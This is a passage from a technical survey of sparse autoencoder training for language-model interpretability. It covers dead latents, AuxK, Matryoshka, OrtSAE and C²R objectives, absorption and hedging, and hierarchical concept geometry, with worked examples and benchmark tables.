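AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, also asks dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, but at a much lower cost. Let e = x − x̂ be the error of the ordinary reconstruction, and let ê be the output of the k_aux dead latents with the largest values. The total loss is

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

Typical settings are k_aux = 512, α = 1/32 and a window of 10 million tokens. For other models, k_aux is a power of two close to half the number of dimensions in the model's activations. The encoder has already calculated the dead latents' values, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation.

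Suppose the error is (0, 1), and a dead latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.5. The latent contributes (0.3, 0.4), which leaves a squared distance from the error of 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. Raising the value to 0.8 lowers this to 0.36, and turning the direction towards (0, 1) lowers it further. Training does both, until the latent's value is large enough to rank among the top k on some inputs.

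Without a remedy, up to 90% of latents died in a 2-million-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small. AuxK and initializing the encoder to align with the decoder accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With both, 7% of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That run stopped before converging, and in the GPT-2 tests the number of dead latents usually kept falling with further training.

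If the code applies a ReLU to the dead latents' values, AuxK still gives no gradient to those with a negative z. In one layer of ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that AuxK reduced the dead share from about 75% to 25% and then made no more progress, while centring the activations kept the share near zero. Zhuo and colleagues' formula for their version of AuxK keeps negative values, which should avoid the problem, so it is worth checking which version the code implements.

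### Practice since 2025

For JumpReLU dictionaries, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends a small penalty on every latent that doesn't fire, so that the latent gets a gradient immediately instead of after millions of tokens without firing. It also sets each encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training. The sparsity penalty increases throughout training.

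In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared this penalty with AuxK on Qwen3-8B. Their TopK variants with AuxK had about 3% dead latents, and JumpReLU with the penalty had 41%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's method, because the other half of the method requires encoder offsets, which these dictionaries don't have.

| Dictionary | Latents | Share dead | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
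| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 34 million | 65% | 10 million tokens |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, 2024 | 16 million | 7% | 10 million tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B attention outputs, 2025 | 1 million | below 1% | 10 million tokens |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, TopK variants, 2026 | 32,768 per layer | 3.0–3.2% | 8.2 million tokens |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU, 2026 | 32,768 per layer | 41% | 8.2 million tokens |

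When latents die is a good guide to why they die. If most are dead before training, the first things to check are the average activation and the number of dimensions in use. If they die while the sparsity limit is tightening, a slower schedule or a lower learning rate may help. If they die only at a low L0, AuxK or a higher L0 is the better choice.

### "Dead" latents that still fire

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. At an L0 of 15, the number of dead latents rose in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, although both used AuxK. Many of these latents did fire, but so rarely that they met the test's criterion for being dead.

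The researchers suspect that such a latent results from training settling into a poor solution. In a language model, it might instead represent a very rare concept, but that is unlikely here because even the rarest features were set to occur about 500 times in a million samples.

In Matryoshka SAEs, part of the problem was AuxK itself. Their dictionaries had nested parts of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, each of which had to reconstruct the activation alone. A dead latent among the first 128 should help with the large error that those 128 leave, but standard AuxK trains it on the much smaller error of the full dictionary. The researchers therefore gave each part its own loss:

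$$L_{aux,m} = s_m\,\lVert (x-\hat{x}_m)-\hat{e}_m\rVert^2$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and ê_m is the output of the dead latents among those that belong to this prefix but not to a smaller one. The factor s_m reduces the loss when few of those latents are dead. This loss produced better dictionaries with fewer dead latents, especially at a low L0, but some latents were still dead.

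### Interpretable or merely active?

A revived latent isn't necessarily useful. The nearly silent latents that Anthropic examined in February 2024 had no obvious interpretation. Their encoder directions were almost identical, and their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones. Many of them would count as alive over a long enough window. Ayonrinde suspects that many revived latents remain underused and proposes extending AuxK to latents that fire much less often than their rank in the dictionary would predict.

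The best evidence that more live latents can mean more concepts comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent with an F1 score above 0.7. An ordinary dictionary of 8,192 latents captured 73, and one with centred activations captured 127. Even a centred dictionary of 2,048 captured 100. But centring prevents latents from dying, so this doesn't show that latents revived by AuxK are equally good. Testing that would mean recording which latents AuxK revives, then comparing random examples of their firings with random examples from latents that fire equally often and never died.

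A dictionary with fewer dead latents can still be worse. Rescaling each ESM3 activation to a standard size reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, never had dead latents but matched the true features poorly. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs assign every latent a quota of tokens in each batch, so by design none are dead, whatever they represent.

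Dead latents are sometimes the right result. In *Broken Latents*, the tied SAE learned all four true features, and its four spare latents died. A dictionary for a language model has no spare latents, so a large share of dead ones usually means lost capacity. When comparing two of these dictionaries, it helps to match the number of live latents rather than the nominal width, and then to test those latents on labelled concepts.

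## Training objectives that reduce absorption and splitting

No choice of width and L0 removes absorption without causing another failure, so researchers have tried changing the loss. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation with several dictionaries of different sizes, while OrtSAE and C²R penalize latents whose directions overlap. All three keep the ordinary encoder and decoder, so people can use the trained dictionary like any other.

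### Nested reconstruction

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and divides the list at several sizes. The smallest level might contain the first 2,048 latents, the next one the first 6,144, and the last one the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues train every level to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,L_{aux}$$

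Here x̂_m is the decoder's output from the first m latents, the sum runs over the sizes of the levels, and L_aux is the usual AuxK loss for dead latents. In the BatchTopK version, the encoder runs once and the limit on active latents applies once, to the whole dictionary. The levels therefore share latent values and differ only in how many latents the decoder uses. A latent in the smallest level affects every term of the sum, while one found only in the largest level affects just the last term.

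The 100-input example shows why this works against absorption. The parent occurs alone in 20 inputs and together with the child in 5. Suppose the parent's latent is in the inner level of a two-level dictionary and the child's latent is in the outer level:

| Squared error | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Inner level, 20 inputs with the parent alone | 0 | 0 |
| Inner level, 5 inputs with both | 5 | 10 |
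| Outer level, all inputs | 0 | 0 |

The inner level has no latent for the child, so its error is 1 on each shared input even in the faithful dictionary. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent doesn't fire on those inputs, and the inner level can't use the child latent that has taken over the parent's direction. The inner reconstruction therefore lacks both features, and the error doubles. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the last row, where absorption adds no error. In the original toy model, absorption reduced the L1 penalty by 2.9 units per 100 inputs, which is about 0.00009 after multiplying by the λ of 0.00003, so an extra error of 5 far outweighs it.

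The comparison is closer with BatchTopK, because absorption frees an active latent on each shared input. In an ordinary SAE, absorption is worthwhile if reusing that latent reduces the error at all. In the two-level dictionary, absorption also adds an error of 1 to the inner term. It therefore lowers the total error only if the freed latent reduces the error by more than 1 in the outer term, or by more than 0.5 in each term if it belongs to the inner level. A parent feature that contributes little to the activation can still be absorbed, so some absorption should remain.

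The protection also requires a level boundary between the parent and child latents. If both are in the same level, every reconstruction that includes the parent also includes the child, so the loss does not favor keeping the parent active. If several boundaries separate them, the missing parent direction adds to the error at each one.

### Results in toy and language models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could occur only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on this data, each with 20 latents. The ordinary SAE showed the usual gaps from absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly, with small overlaps between some directions.

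They then trained dictionaries on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

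The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The Matryoshka SAEs had five levels, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

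The small loss in reconstruction is expected, since absorption lets a dictionary reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. At higher values of L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either dictionary's reconstructions. The extra training time depends on the number of levels.

In dictionaries of 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% of the Matryoshka ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Matryoshka training also reduces composition, the merging of several concepts into one latent.

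In the 36,864-latent Matryoshka SAE, about 32 latents fired on an average token, and 22 of them came from the smallest, innermost level, which held only the first sixteenth of the dictionary. The low-numbered latents are therefore a good place to start looking for a general concept.

On a model trained only on chess games, Matryoshka SAEs represented the board about as well as other designs, but somewhat worse at high L0. The researchers suggest that an L0 of 150 or more is large for a model with only 512 dimensions. Still, the gains on first letters may not carry over to every kind of feature.

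### The number and weight of the levels

In shorter runs of 200 million tokens, Bussmann and colleagues varied the design:

| Change from five equally weighted levels | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Worse | The language model's predictions suffer less |
| Ten levels | Slightly better | Predictions and interpretability scores are clearly worse |
| Weights in proportion to the latents each level adds | Worse | Predictions are about as good as with BatchTopK |
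| No gradient from outer levels to inner latents | Better at low L0 | Predictions and sparse probing are worse |

They also tried choosing new level sizes at random for every batch, which gave similar or slightly worse results. They concluded that the exact number of levels isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

In the last row of the table, outer levels can't influence inner latents, so each inner level learns just as a small dictionary would. This reduces absorption but also makes the latents worse at identifying concepts, as one would expect if small dictionaries have a problem of their own.

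### Inner levels hedge

That problem is hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues object that the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs. The smallest level of the 65,536-latent dictionary described above has 2,048 latents, and they had found much more hedging at that width than in wide dictionaries.

The 100-input example gives an idea of the size of the effect. A single parent latent with no child latent beside it had the lowest error when it tilted about 13 degrees towards the child. Now let this latent form the inner level, with weight β in the loss, and give the child a latent in the outer level. Suppose each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The child latent can fix the reconstruction on the 5 shared inputs, but it can't remove the unwanted child component on the 20 inputs with the parent alone, because its value can't be negative.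 The total error is

$$E(\theta) = \beta\,\big[20\sin^2\theta + 5\,(1-\sin 2\theta)\big] + 20\sin^2\theta$$

which is lowest when tan 2θ = β / (2 + 2β):

| Weight of the inner level | Best tilt | Child component relative to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 13 degrees | 0.24 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka SAE) | 7 degrees | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 3 degrees | 0.05 |
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | none | 0 |

The outer level roughly halves the hedging in a standard Matryoshka SAE. This calculation leaves out sparsity, so it can't show absorption. Setting β to 0 removes both the hedging and the term that protected the parent latent.

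### Reweighting the levels

Absorption subtracts part of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds part of it. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed a balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives each level a weight of its own so that the two effects roughly cancel:

$$L = \sum_{m} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha\,L_{aux}$$

S_m is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents, and it is zero for BatchTopK.

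They tested this on a parent feature that occurred in 25% of inputs and three child features, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences. The inner level contained only the parent's latent. When the inner level had no weight, the parent latent's encoder had a negative component for each child. When the inner reconstruction alone determined the parent latent, these components were positive. With an inner-level weight of 0.25, the SAE was almost perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so this shows that a balanced loss preserves a good dictionary but doesn't show that it finds one from a random start.

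For Gemma 2 2B, they trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 40 and levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The outermost level always had a weight of 1, and each smaller level had the weight of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the smallest level to the largest. Ten training runs for each multiplier gave these results:

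- A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on splitting, on sparse probing, and on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's probe.
- Absorption was still low at 0.75.
- Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, improved at higher multipliers.

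The last two tests both measure how well a dictionary separates concepts, so they should agree, and the researchers don't fully understand why they didn't. The weighting Bussmann and colleagues tried also shifted emphasis to the outer levels and also did worse on spurious correlation removal. A multiplier of 0.75 is a sensible setting to try, but the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

A single weight also can't suit every child. In a variant of the toy model, the three children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences. The best weight the researchers found was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly too weak on the rarest.

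This pattern matters when testing such a dictionary. In an ordinary SAE, the pressure towards absorption is strongest for common special cases. In a reweighted Matryoshka SAE, the parent latent may miss the rare ones first, while common ones make it respond too strongly. Chanin and colleagues suggest that future work could learn a separate weight for each latent.

### Public dictionaries with a Matryoshka loss

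*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the Gemma Scope collection, as JumpReLU SAEs trained with an additional Matryoshka loss. They cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and come in versions with a small, medium or large target L0. The dictionaries in that study had about 16,000 or 262,000 latents.

The same paper lists Llama Scope, a 2024 collection for Llama 3.1 8B, as plain JumpReLU. Researchers who use Llama Scope or the original Gemma Scope can therefore expect about as much absorption as in an ordinary SAE. A latent from Gemma Scope 2 still needs a recall test on special cases, because a Matryoshka loss reduces absorption but does not rule it out.

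SAEBench has also released a Matryoshka dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) started from this dictionary in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, where they aimed to make useful latents more consistent across training runs and values of L0.

### Distilling a reusable core

The method of Martin-Linares and Ling repeats four steps:

1. Take the latents in the smallest level of a trained Matryoshka SAE, and score each one by its effect on the language model's next-token loss. On one token, the score is |a(g · d)|, where a is the latent's value, d its decoder direction, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The latent's overall score is a high percentile, such as the 99th, across many tokens.
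2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Copy the core's encoder directions into a new SAE and freeze them. Start everything else from scratch, including the core's decoder directions and encoder offsets.
4. Train the new SAE with the core included in every level, then return to step 1.

After seven rounds of distillation at a target L0 of 320, they kept the 197 latents that had survived the last two selections and used those latents' encoder directions to train new dictionaries at targets from 20 to 640. As a control, they trained a dictionary with 197 random directions in place of the distilled ones. The random latents gradually stopped firing, while the distilled ones stayed in use. This shows that the distilled directions help with reconstruction, but not that each stands for one concept.

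The new dictionaries had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench's tests, but interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values.

There are two plausible reasons why a frozen core would reduce absorption. A parent latent normally has to subtract the child's direction from its encoder to stop firing on a special case, and a frozen direction can't change in this way. The main version of the method also exempts the core from the limit on active latents, so silencing a core latent doesn't free a slot for another latent. The exemption can't be the whole explanation, because a version that counted the core towards the limit showed similar trends. However, if a latent had already developed a gap before it was selected for the core, freezing would copy that gap into every later dictionary.

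Finding the core requires seven extra training runs, after which each new dictionary takes about as much compute to train as a normal Matryoshka SAE. Few latents survived from round to round at target L0s of 20 to 80, and training collapsed after one round at 640.

### Penalizing overlapping directions

An absorbed child latent writes both its own direction and its parent's, so its decoder direction overlaps with that of the parent latent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize this overlap directly. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction, square the cosine similarity, and average over all h latents:

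$$L_{ort} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big( \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2$$

They add this to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE with a weight of γ = 0.25.

Suppose the parent and child features are at right angles. In a faithful dictionary, their two latents have a similarity of 0 and add nothing to the penalty's sum. With full absorption, the similarity is 0.71, so each latent adds 0.5. Full splitting leaves no parent latent, but two of the narrow latents both include the parent's direction, so their similarity is 0.5 and each adds 0.25. The penalty also discourages composition, because a "red square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the latents for "red" and "square".

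Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents at each step would take too long, so the researchers randomly divide the latents into eight groups of 8,192 and look for each latent's closest match only within its group. They can also calculate the penalty only every fifth step and multiply its weight by five, with nearly the same results. Two overlapping latents share a group about one time in eight. Even with the penalty calculated every fifth step, they are compared roughly 6,000 times over a training run of 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048.

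At an L0 of 70 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with BatchTopK. The tables for layer 20 of two models, also at an L0 of 70, give the exact figures:

| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Absorption | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.015 | 0.349 |
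| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.148 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.022 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.070 | 0.316 |

Composition here means the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain. OrtSAE removes about half of the absorption in these layers and lowers variance explained by less than one percentage point. The Matryoshka SAE removes most of the absorption but lowers variance explained by three to five points.

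Korznikov and colleagues describe a BatchTopK latent that fired only on the word "Queen". Its direction was almost exactly a sum of the directions of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The BatchTopK latent had apparently absorbed the broader concept.

The OrtSAE paper also reports that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a similarity below 0.2 to every latent in the BatchTopK dictionary. The corresponding figure for BatchTopK was 1.5%. The paper presents this as a sign that OrtSAE discovers new features, but a penalty that pushes directions apart will produce unusual ones whether or not they match anything in the model.

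A more basic objection is that a model's own features may overlap. The directions for "cat" and "dog" could well be similar, and a penalty on similarity pushes their latents apart even if they are. In OrtSAE, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was close to the value for random directions. That is right only if the model's features are spread out almost as evenly, and nobody knows whether they are. The three designs had similar interpretability scores, which suggests that the distortion isn't severe.

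### A penalty that compares inputs

C²R, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, also looks for latents with similar directions, but its penalty depends on how the latents fire across a whole batch. Let z_i be the list of latent i's values on all the inputs in the batch, and let ‖z_i‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. Jin and colleagues add this term to the loss:

$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \rho_i^2 \, \big( \lVert z_i \rVert + \lVert z_{j(i)} \rVert \big)$$

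Here j(i) is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent i, and ρ_i is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The factor ρ² limits the penalty to latents with overlapping directions.

The term in brackets is the pair penalty, which increases when a concept is divided between latents. Suppose a concept occurs in 25 inputs with strength 1. One latent that covers all of them has ‖z‖ = √25 = 5. If one latent covers 20 of the inputs and another covers the other 5, the sum of their norms is √20 + √5 = 6.71. An L1 penalty is 25 in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the split.

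C²R keeps the extra training time small by using two shortcuts from OrtSAE. It compares latents only within random groups of 8,192, and it applies the penalty only on every fifth step.

### Testing the guarantee

Jin and colleagues describe C²R as having a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, provided that a certain condition holds. The 100-input example shows what the guarantee covers. As in the earlier proof, let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On the 5 shared inputs, the parent latent then has the value 1 − δ and the child latent √(1 + δ²), so the pair penalty is

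$$S(\delta) = \sqrt{20 + 5(1-\delta)^2} + \sqrt{5 + 5\delta^2}$$

(The paper calls this quantity α. Its printed formula for the child latent's direction reverses the meaning of α = 0, but the text and the proofs use it as here.)

| | δ = 0 | δ = 1/3 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent, ‖z‖ | 5.00 | 4.71 | 4.47 |
| Child latent, ‖z‖ | 2.24 | 2.36 | 3.16 |
| Pair penalty | 7.24 | 7.07 | 7.63 |
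| Gate, ρ² | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Gated penalty | 0 | 0.71 | 3.82 |

Full absorption has a higher pair penalty than no absorption, as intended. But the lowest value is in between, at one third, where the parent latent fires at only 0.67 on the shared inputs. In general, the minimum is at

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

where A is the sum of the parent's squared strengths over the inputs without the child, and B is the sum of the child's own squared strengths. In the example, A is 20 and B is 5. The paper's condition is that δ lies above this value. Only there does the pair penalty push towards less absorption, and below it the push is towards more.

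In trained dictionaries, the median ratio of A to B was 81.56, which puts the minimum near 0.10. For a typical pair, the pair penalty alone would therefore leave the parent latent at about 90% of its proper strength when the child is present. The condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs that showed absorption. The remaining pairs had little absorption to begin with, which is consistent with this analysis.

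The pair penalty favours a fully absorbed dictionary over a faithful one whenever the parent occurs with the child more often than alone. For example, if the parent occurs alone in 5 inputs and with the child in 20, the penalty is 9.47 without absorption and 8.56 with full absorption.

The gate changes the result. If the parent and child features are at right angles, ρ² is zero in a faithful dictionary, and the gated penalty is lowest for that dictionary in both examples. Near δ = 0, the protection therefore comes from separating the directions, as in OrtSAE, rather than from the inequality behind the guarantee. If the two features overlap in the model itself, the gate stays partly open even for a faithful pair, and the pull towards partial absorption can return. A parent latent that still fires on the special cases may fire too weakly, so developers should use examples of those cases to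 set a monitor's alarm threshold.

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the penalty. Without the gate, the absorption rate was 0.052, slightly below the 0.059 of the full method. But the score for preserving the language model's predictions (at best 1) fell from 0.963 to 0.844, and the average similarity between neighbouring latents rose from 0.10 to 0.43. Because the dictionary was so damaged, its low absorption rate is weak evidence about the pair penalty's value.

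### What C²R achieves in practice

Jin and colleagues trained all four designs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. These are the absorption rates:

| Test | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, average of five runs | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, twice the training text | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
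| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

C²R removes well over half of the absorption in every row. The Matryoshka SAE had a lower rate than C²R on Llama and in every test on Gemma, although the paper says that C²R had the lowest rate on both 8B models. On Qwen, all the rates are too low for their order to mean much. BatchTopK's rate of 0.007 might also mean that its dictionary has no good letter latents.

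C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is consistent but not large. In the five runs on Gemma, their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.047 to 0.084 for C²R and 0.062 to 0.102 for OrtSAE).

Jin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training lowers absorption but worsens reconstruction, though the difference is small on their own measure. On a scale where 1 means that the language model's predictions are fully preserved, the averages over the five runs were 0.960 for Matryoshka, 0.962 for BatchTopK and 0.963 for C²R. Matryoshka and C²R tied for the best score in layer 20 of Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues measured a larger difference in variance explained, so the worse reconstruction matters more to users who need accurate activations than to those who need only accurate predictions.

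The evidence on splitting is much weaker than the evidence on absorption. Across the five runs, BatchTopK used an average of 1.10 latents per letter and C²R used 1.04, or about 28.5 and 27 latents for all 26 letters. There was little splitting to reduce at an L0 of 100, at least of the coarse kind this test detects. The clearest sign that any of these objectives reduces splitting is the drop from three latents to one that Bussmann and colleagues found at an L0 of 40.

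The weight of the C²R penalty controls the trade-off:

| Weight | Absorption | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (BatchTopK) | 0.199 | 0.960 |
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.952 |

The researchers chose a weight of 5, the largest that didn't harm the predictions. Someone who needs complete recall more than accurate reconstruction might reasonably choose a higher weight. C²R left 0.9% of latents dead in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 4.6% for OrtSAE and 0.06% for BatchTopK.

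It is unclear how well C²R protects rare concepts. Its penalty grows with how often and how strongly a latent fires. Jin and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps new and rare latents from being pushed in the wrong direction too early, but it also weakens the pressure against absorption when the parent is rare. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears in only about 2% of 2,048-token batches. To check whether rarity made absorption worse, the researchers compared each letter's frequency with its absorption rate and found that rare letters did not have higher rates. However, they describe the dictionary in that check as a BatchTopK SAE and don't mention the C²R penalty. And even a rare letter such as Q is far more common than many concepts a safety monitor would look for.

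C²R can be added to other designs. With TopK, it reduced the absorption rate from 0.268 to 0.075. With OrtSAE, which already separates the directions, the rate fell only from 0.061 to 0.052. Combining it with Matryoshka levels would be more interesting, because the nested loss does not protect parents and children in the same level, and a penalty on overlap could. The paper's compatibility tests covered TopK, OrtSAE and AbsTopK, a variant with positive and negative latent values, but not Matryoshka SAEs.

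## General and specific concepts: building and testing hierarchies

Matryoshka SAEs, OrtSAE and C²R help a general latent stay active alongside the latents for its special cases, but the dictionary is still a flat list that doesn't record, for example, that a mammal is a kind of animal. Other researchers build these links into the SAE itself or test whether they can recover them afterwards. Both approaches depend on how the model arranges general and specific concepts.

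### How a model arranges a category

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which computes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Words with larger dot products get higher probabilities.

Suppose someone adds a vector for "animal" to the activation. This should make "dog" and "eagle" more likely without favouring either, because otherwise the vector would also contain something about mammals or birds. The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word. It follows that a specific concept has two parts at right angles to each other:

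$$\text{mammal} = \text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal})$$

The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" share a component that represents "animal". The parts specific to each lie in a low-dimensional subspace at right angles to that component, where they form the corners of a triangle.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% had, on average, close to the predicted dot product with that vector, while random words had a dot product near zero. The parent concept's vector was nearly at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and its own. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those between mammal and reptile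 words by −0.06.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles would appear almost anywhere. Park and colleagues first rescale the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, and in 2,048 dimensions two random directions are nearly at right angles. The same pattern appeared for categories filled with random objects and for untrained word vectors. "Joy" was also at right angles to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

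The objection has force because, if the "parent" is defined as the average of its members, any group of unrelated words whose vectors have length one and are at right angles passes the test. For three such vectors a, b and c, the parent is p = (a + b + c)/3. Then a · p and p · p are both 1/3, so a − p is at right angles to p, as the test requires.

The original paper partly addresses this with controls. When Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors and estimated parent and child from separate samples of words, the right angles disappeared, with cosines of around −0.2, but they remained with the real vectors. Related concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors in the real model but not in the shuffled one. For an SAE, this shared part of the vectors matters more than whether the angles are exactly 90 degrees.

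*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simple explanation for this geometry. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. Word vectors calculated from co-occurrence alone had the same approximate right angles as Gemma's. Their main directions of variation separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. The hierarchy is real, but the model doesn't need a special mechanism to produce it.

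Most SAEs are trained on activations from the middle layers, which Park and colleagues' method can't handle. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied these layers by learning linear maps between child concepts and their parents, such as "Osaka" and "Japan". They fitted the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent for 68% of places, 93% of organizations and 52% of research topics. Editing the activation along the learned directions shifted the model's output to favor a different parent in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain.

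The information occupied only about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and each domain had its own subspace. Middle layers seem to hold hierarchies in a form that a linear method can read, though this doesn't establish the exact right angles.

### Why a flat dictionary fits badly

Suppose the animal part has length 1, the parts specific to mammals and birds each have length 0.5, and all three are at right angles to each other. The full vectors for "mammal" and "bird" then have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.89 with "animal". Park and colleagues point out that a flat dictionary with one latent for each concept would hold three directions that are hard to tell apart.

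If the encoder and decoder use the same directions, an average bird gives the bird latent a value of 1.12, and an average mammal gives it 0.89. A threshold can separate the two, but a mammal feature 25% stronger than usual would give the latent about the same value as an average bird.

Park and colleagues suggest representing "animal" and the differences "mammal − animal" and "bird − animal" instead. These directions are well separated, but every mammal now needs two latents, and the sparsity pressure favours using only one. This pressure produces the toy model's absorbed child latent, whose direction p + c is, in Park and colleagues' terms, the full vector for the child. An absorbed latent can therefore have the right direction for its own concept, and the fault is that the general latent stops firing.

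### Conflation: when the special cases disappear

Conflation merges a general concept and its special cases into one direction. For a family of fruits, it compares with the other failures like this:

| | Latents that fire on "apple" | Latents that fire on "pear" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful dictionary | Fruit, apple | Fruit, pear |
| Absorption by the apple latent | Apple | Fruit, pear |
| Complete splitting | Apple | Pear |
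| Conflation | Fruit | Fruit |

*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses "absorption" for the last row, whereas Chanin and colleagues use it for a general latent that fails to activate. A low score on the first-letter test therefore doesn't show whether conflation is present, and a claim that a method "reduces absorption" may apply to only one of the two problems. An appendix to *HiPACE* makes the same distinction.

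The paper derives when conflation pays. Let v be the parent's direction, and let each child have the direction v + αrᵢ, where rᵢ is the part specific to that child. All the vectors v and rᵢ have length one and are at right angles, so α sets how much the children differ from their parent. If k children are present at once, the activation is

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i$$

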